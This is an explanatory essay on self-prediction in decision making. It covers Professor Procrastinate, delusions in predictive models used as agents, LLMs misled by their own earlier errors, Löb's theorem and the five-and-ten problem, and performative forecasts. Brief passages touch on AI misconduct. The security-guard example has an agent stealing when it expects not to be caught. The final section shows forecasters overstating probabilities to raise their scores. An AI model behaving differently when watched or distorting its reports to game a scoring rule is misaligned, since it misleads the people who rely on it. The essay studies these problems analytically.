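Someone who correctly foresees a lapse still has to decide what to do about it. The standard case in philosophy is Professor Procrastinate, who has to decide whether to review a student's paper. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a weaker reviewer and get a second-rate offer. If she accepts but doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the review, but if she accepts, she will freely choose not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Goldman in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used it in an influential 1986 paper. The case has the same structure as the earlier example of putting off a job, with payoffs of 10, 6 and 0 and no chance that the later self will do the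 work.

Actualists hold that what a person ought to do now depends on what she would do afterwards, so they think the professor should decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what she could do, so they think she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to her.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. Even if the student's life depended on getting a job offer, possibilism would require the professor to accept a review that she will not write. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if she won't write it. This reply gives sensible advice, but only by relying on the same forecast that actualists use.

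Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty merely because she is unreliable. It can also imply that people should do terrible things. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody. Under actualism, he should kill one today. Possibilism has a similar weakness, because it does not require people to improve their characters. Suppose a man could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading about the duty to give. Possibilism permits him to play, since he could play and still give.

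Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, say that the professor ought to decline and also that she ought to accept and write the review, though she cannot do both. They deny that this is a contradiction, in an explanation quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). She ought to decline only because she would not write the review. If she did accept and write it, that reason for declining would not hold, and she would have done everything she ought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this view requires rejecting the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

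Securitists take a position between the two camps. They count a forecast of the agent's later behaviour only if she cannot change that behaviour now. If a firm resolution today would make the professor write the review, she cannot use her laziness as a reason to decline. If no resolution today would last, she should decline.

### When a forecast becomes an excuse

Some philosophers object to any use of self-prediction in deciding what to do. Berislav Marušić argues that when an action is up to us, we should decide whether to do it, and that predicting it from evidence evades responsibility. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, replies that a person who cannot settle a later choice now may still be fully responsible for it when the time comes. His example is someone who would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel. Sending an email instead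 may be the right thing to do, and they can do so while accepting that the cruelty would be their own fault.

But an agent's prediction that it will fail later does not justify every action that would be better than that failure. White imagines Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while he can get a laugh or impress people. If he will tell eventually, telling now is better than telling later for no benefit, so a simple expected value calculation supports his choice. White thinks this reasoning is plainly wrong.

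His explanation is that predicting their own failure should not give people reasons they would have to set aside if they were more reliable. If a reason favours the second-best option over the best one but is outweighed, predicting a failure to take the best option does not make that reason count. The laugh is such a reason, because it favours telling the secret over keeping it, but loyalty outweighs it. Sparing the mother's feelings is not, because a kind phone call would spare them too. By the same rule, Professor Procrastinate may decline for the student's sake but not to keep her weekend free.

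White is unsure whether this rule is enough. He describes a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full pack, because she will probably relapse and keeping it would then save her $10. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so the rule allows her to keep the pack. But throwing it away would be a small commitment device, and keeping it makes relapse more likely. Expected value may already explain her mistake, since even a slightly better chance of quitting could be worth more than $10. White is inclined to add that people should put supporting their own resolve ahead of reducing what they lose if they fail.

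### Predicting a choice while making it

Philosophers also dispute whether people can assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between now. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people cannot, which Levi summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments is that such probabilities are useless. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up and think you will probably stay in bed. This is no reason to stay in bed. It is no reason to get up either, and if it did persuade you to get up, the prediction would be wrong. Another argument starts from the idea that a person's probabilities are the odds at which they would bet. If someone offers you a bet that costs $1 and pays $100 if you get up, you may accept it and get up to win. Your acceptance then reflects how much you want the money, not how likely you were, before the offer, to get up.

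Wlodek Rabinowicz questions both arguments in *Does Practical deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). He separates a strong thesis, that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to its options, from a weak one, that it assigns none of them a probability of zero or one. In his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi defends his position but rejects Rabinowicz's weak thesis. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options. According to Vavova's summary, he also argues that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory. Liu and Price defend the thesis against Hájek by treating it as a special case of how people know their own present states of mind.

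The argument from uselessness seems too weak to support the strong thesis. A guest who has not decided whether to go to a party can sensibly tell the host there is an 80% chance she will come, and the host can use that figure even though it does not help the guest decide. The betting argument is stronger, but it works only if probabilities have to be betting odds. White adds, and Levi agrees, that the thesis, even if true, covers only the choice a person is making now, so it does not rule out the professor predicting what she will do after accepting.

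Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that you can still make a choice when you are already certain what you will choose. Suppose a trusted friend tells you that you will decide to adopt a child, and you believe it. You still have to think through the reasons and decide, but you can do so without doubting your friend. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that no decision can affect. A genetic illness may have a 30% chance of developing whatever the patient does, which makes it uncertain but beyond the patient's control, while the adoption is certain and still depends on your decision. An opponent could insist that you must briefly set the prediction aside to choose. Hieronymi mainly replies that this seems neither natural nor necessary.

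On this view, Professor Procrastinate predicts that she will choose differently from how she thinks she should. She cannot rely on her later self to act on the reasons she accepts now. Hieronymi thinks the best response is usually a strategy that changes the prediction, such as a side bet that the professor would lose by not writing the review. If no such strategy is available, she should decline, because merely resolving more firmly to write the review would put the student at risk.

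## What goes wrong when a model that predicts agents is used as an agent?

When a model trained to predict other agents is used as an agent, it can misjudge itself because it learned to predict their behaviour rather than its own. It can act as if it knew what they knew, or as if it will later act as they would. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe both errors and propose correcting them by training the model further on its own actions.

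### From predictor to agent

A sequence predictor gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence, based on the items before it. Language models do this for text. To turn a predictor into an agent, engineers train it on records of other agents attempting a task. Each record lists observations and actions and opens with a mark for success or failure. To make the model act, they give it the success mark and the history so far, and sample an action from

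P(action | history, success)

The system carries out the action, adds it and the next observation to the history, and repeats the process. The Decision Transformer, a well-known version, uses the total reward still wanted instead of a success mark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that it learns to predict the recorded actions without Q-learning's value updates.

A model that predicts grandmasters' moves can be used to play chess. But Douglas and colleagues argue that such an agent can do worse than the agents it predicts, even if it predicts them perfectly. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the error is that the agent applies predictions about others to itself.

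### Auto-suggestive delusions

Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before every rise and sells before every fall, always at a profit. The records show the trades and the profits but not what the expert knew. If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to buy or sell and will profit after either.

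When the model trades for itself, it picks buying or selling at random. If it buys, it predicts that it will certainly profit, although the real chance is 50%, because it treats its own purchase as evidence that the price is about to rise. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors auto-suggestive delusions. Douglas and colleagues give an example for language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it, because people who named an author in the training text usually knew who the author was.

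The remedy in theory is to distinguish conditioning on an action from intervening. Let θ be the hidden fact (whether the price will rise), a the action and o the outcome. Conditioning on a means updating one's beliefs about θ, as an observer should after seeing the expert act. Intervening, written do(a), means treating the action as set independently of θ, so beliefs about θ stay as they were:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

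P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

Both sums run over the possible values of θ. For the chance of a profit after buying, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives ½. An agent that intervenes can still learn from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. (Designers of theoretical universal agents face the same choice.)

An agent must know what causes what to intervene correctly. If a large purchase itself pushed the price up, the buyer would be right to expect a rise. The two formulas also agree if the model's input includes everything the expert saw, because the action then adds no information about θ.

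Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. If the model conditions on its own actions, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, rather than any given other arm, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A pull that pays nothing is evidence against the arm and multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75, or ⅓. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, so the model grows more confident in an arm each time it pulls it, even when it wins nothing.

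In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the conditioning agent mostly pulled a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. The intervening agent tried more arms and favoured the best one by the end of all three runs.

The success mark can also cause a delusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are impossible. Every record that opens with a success mark comes from an easy task, so an agent that always starts from that mark will act as if its task were easy.

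### Learning from someone who knows more

Ortega and colleagues' practical remedy is counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, an expert who knows θ reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the learner assigns to the expert's choice. The learner's own action stays in the history. Because the learner chose it without knowing θ, the action carries no information about θ, and training teaches the learner to stop treating it as evidence.

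This needs an expert on hand during training. Ortega and colleagues consider the problem open when only recordings are available. Once the learner departs from a recording, that recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a different θ. Even a recording of every possible sequence would not solve this without assumptions about the hidden facts. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) makes such assumptions by separating facts that only the expert sees from facts that nobody sees. In its airline example, the people setting prices know about seasonal demand but not fluctuations in operating costs.

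A student may learn nothing from a teacher that is always right if the teacher's advice depends on information the student can't see. In a proof in *PAST* (2026), a student writes a string of random bits, and the answer is correct if all the bits are the same. The teacher knows one random bit, hidden from the student, and always gets the answer right by recommending that bit at every position. Because the student can't see the bit, the advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1 from its point of view, which is how it already chooses its bits. It therefore learns nothing, and with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time, although it could succeed every time by repeating its first bit.

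Engineers now face this problem in self-distillation, where a model with extra information teaches a copy that lacks it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, suggests that the extra information is safe if the copy can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. In one study the review covers, teaching with extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

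The second error can occur without hidden facts. In Douglas and colleagues' three-cards game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose every card at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so ½ × ¼ = ⅛ of all players start with a diamond and win. Another ½ × ½ = ¼ start with a heart and win. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

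⅛ / (⅛ + ¼) = ⅓

An agent that samples from the model's predictions for winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because every winner who started with a diamond played two more diamonds. The model's value for a first diamond is Q(h, a; m) = ¼, where m is the random players' policy, but the value under the agent's own policy π is 1.

Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It makes the agent too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row, like the pessimist who never put off a job. Unlike the pessimist, the agent sometimes takes the option it underrates, so its games contain the evidence that would correct it.

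Suppose engineers now retrain the model on the agent's games and again sample from its predictions for winners. A first diamond now wins every time and a first heart half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of a diamond first | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 to 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 3/4 |
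| 2 | 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 4 to 1 | 9/10 |

After ten rounds, the agent starts with a diamond 99.8% of the time.

### When retraining works

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The task must have finitely many states, actions and steps, and a reward that is either given or withheld at the end. The starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state (full support). The proof also assumes that each round computes the success-conditioned policy exactly, as if from unlimited data.

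With only one step, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

π₀(a) × (chance that a succeeds)ᵏ

where π₀ is the starting policy. As k grows, the actions with the highest chance of success crowd out the rest. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards. The last moves improve first, and the earlier moves then adjust to what those later moves can achieve. Full support is necessary because an action that starts with no chance never gains one.

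The theorem does not specify how quickly the model comes to favour better actions. If one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, the odds in favour of the better one take about 34 rounds to double.

Delusions are easier to remove. When the model picks its own trades, half of its purchases lose money, so retraining it on those results teaches it the correct 50% chance of a profit. This requires real outcomes but no expert. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a language model's own text to its training data and retraining it confirms its delusions.

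### Two small experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the padlock game, a player flips one of 15 switches per turn until the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, but the last five are random in each game. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. The model can learn only the first ten digits, but it still predicts that its flips of the last five switches will open the lock, as the experts' flips did.

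The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's forecast that the lock will open and the correct forecast. A forecast of certain success when the true chance is 25% would score 1.386. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, made its forecasts much more accurate, cutting the measure from 1.386 to 0.177. But its play barely changed, as it opened the lock 16.3% of the time before retraining and 17.1% after. A model trained only on random play opened it 0.05% of the time, so the experts' records were still valuable.

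In the other experiment, a model with 2.7 million parameters learned tic-tac-toe from all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against a random opponent. Douglas and colleagues retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. They scored a win as 1 and a draw as ½, and measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's policy conditioned on winning and its unconditioned policy.

| | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
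|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Play improved, as the theory predicts, but incoherence fell and then rose again. This rise does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem only establishes that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Even in the three-cards game, the incoherence from the first card rises slightly, from 0.057 to 0.059, before it shrinks. The experiment also doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better scores, since extra practice could have raised them for other reasons.

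### Language models and their own words

Douglas and colleagues left large language models to later work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how a model's own words affect what it does next, which is different from testing whether it can predict its behaviour when asked.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closest to testing delusion directly. Armstrong put a forced "Yes" or "No" into a model's own turn, for instance as its answer to whether chess is a sport, then asked whether chess is physically demanding. A forced answer is not evidence about chess, but it shifted the second answer in all 22 open models tested (0.5 to 72 billion parameters). Removing a single pattern from a model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The shift is not always a mistake, though, because in the main version the model plays a random adult answering a survey, and one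 answer from such a person is good evidence about the next.

Past errors provide a clearer case. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into their earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the more often models made a new mistake at turn 100, even though the scoring did not penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Larger models coped better with long histories but not with histories full of errors. One explanation, which resembles predictor-policy incoherence, is that the model treats the errors as evidence of an unreliable author and continues as that author would. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated household tasks. Adding records of failed actions to an agent's history lowered its later success, and the added length did not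 fully explain the drop.

Models also correct themselves less readily than they correct others. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Tsui traces this to training data in which authors rarely retract what they have just written. But the 64.5% figure comes from planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

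A model can also fail to mention an error without having accepted it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a false claim from a model's reasoning and presented it as if it came from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models then pointed out the error more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points in most settings. But even when the claim stayed in their own reasoning, models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error.

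### Does reinforcement learning remove the effects?

Reinforcement learning resembles Douglas and colleagues' remedy, since it trains a model on the results of its own actions, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In Sinha and colleagues' task, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. But Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have made the models pursue success instead of continuing the pattern, or the models may have worked more independently because their earlier reasoning was deleted from the history. In other models, deleting the history also reduced the effect of earlier errors.

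Tsui's results suggest that the training alone is not enough for a model to correct its own errors. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 89% of the time with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off, though the network and its training were the same. With reasoning off, adding the word "Wait" after the error raised accuracy to 79%. Reinforcement learning may not be necessary either, because ordinary training on examples of reasoning that include corrections also removed most of the gap.

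*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up close to Ortega and colleagues' slot machine. The smallest of three Gemma 2 models tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action gave low rewards and a random process had chosen it. Reinforcement learning cut this copying from 70% of choices to 35% when the action was repeated up to ten times, but copying stayed common after many repetitions. The largest model copied the most frequent action only 14% of the time, even without this training.

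Reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that looks like delusion. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models settled on one arm sooner than the original model and more often permanently abandoned the best arm. They may have explored too little rather than drawn a mistaken inference from their own choices. Results for newer models are also mixed. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 correct more of their errors after feedback, but some other models corrected fewer with it, apparently because they persisted with a wrong approach.

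These experiments are less informative about predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns future choices. The closest parallel is how language models choose words. Engineers often use low-temperature sampling, which favours likely words at each step. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to an opening word with only one possible continuation, and a 60% chance to another with ten equally likely continuations. Squaring and rescaling the chances of the opening words, a typical low-temperature adjustment, cuts the 40% to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the chances of whole sentences instead raises it to 82%, because the one sentence that starts with that word has a 40% chance, while each of the other ten has only 6%.

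Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling can favour words with many unlikely continuations in this way, and proposes sampling whole sequences instead. Like the three-cards agent, the low-temperature sampler chooses its first step based on how the original model would continue, although its own continuation will be different. The parallel is imperfect because the sampler is meant to produce likely text, not to earn reward. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that, with realistic amounts of computation, practical methods for sampling whole sequences do not match the intended distribution.

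## Can a belief about one's own choice make itself true?

An agent's belief about its own choice can be true only because the agent holds it. If an agent takes the worse of two options because it believes it will, its belief turns out to be true and it sees no sign of a mistake. By contrast, the trader that misread its own purchases had evidence of its mistake, because it lost money when it had expected a profit. Agents that act on logical proofs give the clearest examples, because one can check every step of their reasoning. Forecasters that give probabilities face a similar problem when a forecast affects the event it predicts.

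### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, then it can prove P. Even if the system is reliable, it can therefore prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

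Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. A system that proved "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would in effect be proving its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the problem, the agent knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays the agent whichever note it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

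This looks safe, since the 5 is never the better choice. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. My search will find it, and because 5 is more than 0, I will take the 5.
3. Taking the 5 pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I will not take the 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
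5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

The agent has now proved the last line, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It never takes the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is vacuously true, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million". Demski and Garrabrant call such a judgement a spurious counterfactual. The agent judges an action to be bad and never takes it, so nothing contradicts the judgement. More thinking does not help, because P is a theorem.

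Checking proofs carefully does not protect an agent from spurious ones. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious program can mislead this agent with a spurious proof that passes the check.

Fallenstein argues in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the trouble comes from comparing actions. To compare two actions, an agent needs a statement about the one it will not take, and that statement can be true merely because the agent does not take that action. An agent that takes any action it can prove will earn at least $7 avoids this problem, because it relies only on a statement about the action it does take. If its proof system is sound (proves only true statements), it will never take the 5. However, someone has to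 choose the threshold, and with a threshold of $4 the agent might take the 5. Fallenstein also considers an agent that keeps a default action unless it can prove that another is better. This agent has to compare actions, so it can end up rejecting the 10 even if the 10 is its default.

### Attempts to repair the agent

Giving the agent less time to search does not reliably help, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. This version also has a benign use, since it shows that two such agents that can prove things about each other's code can end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

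Changing the order of the search helps only in simple worlds. An agent that looks at short proofs first, and acts on whatever they imply about the payoffs, would take the 10, because the true payoffs have a very short proof. But spurious proofs can be short too. As the world becomes harder to predict, proofs of the true payoffs get much longer and spurious proofs do not, so in a complicated world the agent finds a spurious proof first.

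Slepnev proposed a more direct repair, known as the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. A comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that proving one will take the 5 is different from taking it, so a programmer can make the agent take the 10 when it finds such a proof. The rule blocks the spurious proof that taking the 10 pays 0. The agent can easily prove that taking the 10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 pays 0, it could conclude that it does not take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10, and the conclusion would be false, so a sound system cannot contain both proofs.

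One early version needed a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that tells whether any given program will ever stop. According to a discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, a later design called modal UDT can run on an ordinary computer without the oracle or the chicken rule. These designs assume that the agent can prove what its world would do. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed it as an open problem how an agent can reason about actions it can prove it will not take.

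Uncertainty alone does not solve the problem. An agent that uses probabilities can calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the 10, but if it is certain that it will take the 5, this calculation divides by zero. A small chance of a hardware fault avoids this but can give an absurd answer. In an example adapted from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would cost it $100. The agent therefore calculates that taking the 10 is worth 10 − 100 = −90, and takes the 5. Because it takes the 5 whenever it is undamaged, it remains true that only damage could make it take the 10.

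Exploration deals with this by making the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what really happens. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Exploration also needs many similar decisions, so it helps little with a choice the agent makes only once.

Even then, an action can have different results when an agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. If the agent steals only in rare random episodes, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may overlook it, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then steals as a policy, the interviewer will see this in its code and reject it.

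The remaining option is a better account of counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if the agent did something else. Someone outside the problem can swap in a different agent and see that it gets $10, but the agent itself can't do this because it only ever takes one action. People seem to choose sensibly even when their counterfactuals are odd. Someone asked to imagine choosing $5 over $10 might think "I'd have to be blind", but would still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something that formal theories have yet to capture.

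### The procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle

An agent can also fail to reach its goal by relying on proofs about its later choices. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is to press a button at any time. At every step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons: "If I wait, at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that I will press it later. Either way I will press it eventually, so I can wait now." It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

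This is the procrastination paradox. The agent correctly predicts how its later selves will reason. Its mistake is to assume that whatever a later self proves must be true. Humans procrastinate partly because of present bias, which this agent doesn't have.

In a formal system, that assumption amounts to □P → P for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, a system that contains this assumption can prove every statement. An agent whose system is consistent therefore cannot assume that everything a later self proves in the same system is true. Without that assumption, the agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

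The same lack of trust prevents the agent from making harmless changes to itself. Fallenstein and Soares's agent departs from its default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose it considers a small rewrite that would keep its proof system and decision rule. Its designers trust it because it acts only on proofs and they believe that what it proves is true. The agent cannot use that argument for its successor, because it cannot prove that what the successor proves will be true. It therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

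Any remedy for the obstacle risks bringing back the paradox. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* describes a narrow line between agents that become inconsistent by trusting their own reasoning and agents that put tasks off for ever because they trust their later selves without reason. One of two partial remedies that Fallenstein and Soares discuss is to give each successor a weaker proof system, which the agent can trust because its own system is stronger. Each rewrite uses up one level of strength, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times.

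The other is an endless series of sound systems, each of which trusts the next about one class of statements, so the agent can justify any number of rewrites. The class covers claims that some checkable condition holds at every time, such as "for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t". It does not cover claims like "I will press the button at some time", which cause the paradox.

Some readers doubt that the paradox matters in practice, because it requires an endless series of later selves. If there is a last step, the agent has no later self to defer to when it gets there, so it presses the button. Discounting also helps. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and the discount factor γ is 0.9, pressing it one step later is worth at most 0.9, so the agent should press now. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that one theoretical device for letting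 agents reason about each other also permits endless waiting, and it considers a remedy of this kind. A commenter objects that discounting makes a civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies out almost as good as one that never ends.

### What logical induction recovers

An agent that uses probabilities can have a more modest kind of trust in itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats an agent's probabilities for logical statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. Each day the agent updates its prices while a theorem prover settles more statements.

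The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades grows only polynomially with the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. A logical inductor learns, for example, to give a 10% chance that a very distant digit of π is a 7, long before it can compute the digit.

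A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a conjecture a probability above 90%, it gives the conjecture a probability of at least about 90% now. Otherwise, a trader could profit by betting on the difference. This trust is weaker than the assumption that Löb's theorem rules out, because the inductor expects its later beliefs to be reliable but doesn't treat them as certain to be true.

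Self-referential statements stop being contradictory in this setting. One example is the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the statement would be true, and sell if it were clearly above, because the statement would be false. The price therefore approaches 50 cents over time.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and even then a good reasoner can have a poor record for long periods. *Logical Induction* (2016), the fuller account, gives an example in which statements come in growing groups, and all the statements in a group depend on the same hard-to-compute digit of π. An agent that cannot compute the digit should give each statement a 50% chance, but a billion in a row may turn out to be true.

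Logical induction does not tell an agent how to choose, either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless agents, which do whatever they would have committed to before making any observations, and prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their most realistic version, the agent need not know what it will choose later, but it must rate that choice at least as highly as it would if it had worked out what the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They have not yet extended the result to logical inductors, whose early beliefs can be almost anything and so are a poor basis for commitments.

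### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is performative if it influences what it predicts, as when a newspaper's warning about a bank makes customers withdraw their money. Let p be the reported chance of an event and f(p) the chance of the event after the report. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after accounting for its own effects. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

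A scoring rule scores a forecaster's report against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters can maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, provided their reports don't influence the outcome. The quadratic score, for example, is −(y − p)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that proper scoring rules can lose this property when forecasts are performative, meaning that they influence the outcome.

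Suppose f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. The only fixed point is 0.5. With a little algebra, the expected quadratic score comes to −0.05 − 0.8p(1 − p):

| Reported chance | Chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The accurate report has the worst score. Reporting 0 or 1 is slightly inaccurate, but it scores better because it makes the event much easier to predict. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore make the event either nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to happen.

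Weaker influence leads to a subtler error. If f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, the fixed point is 0.7, but the report with the highest expected score is 0.85, which makes the true chance 0.745. The forecaster overstates the chance by about ten percentage points to raise the expected score by less than 0.01.

These examples are not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report is best), there are cases where the only fixed point is not the best report. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

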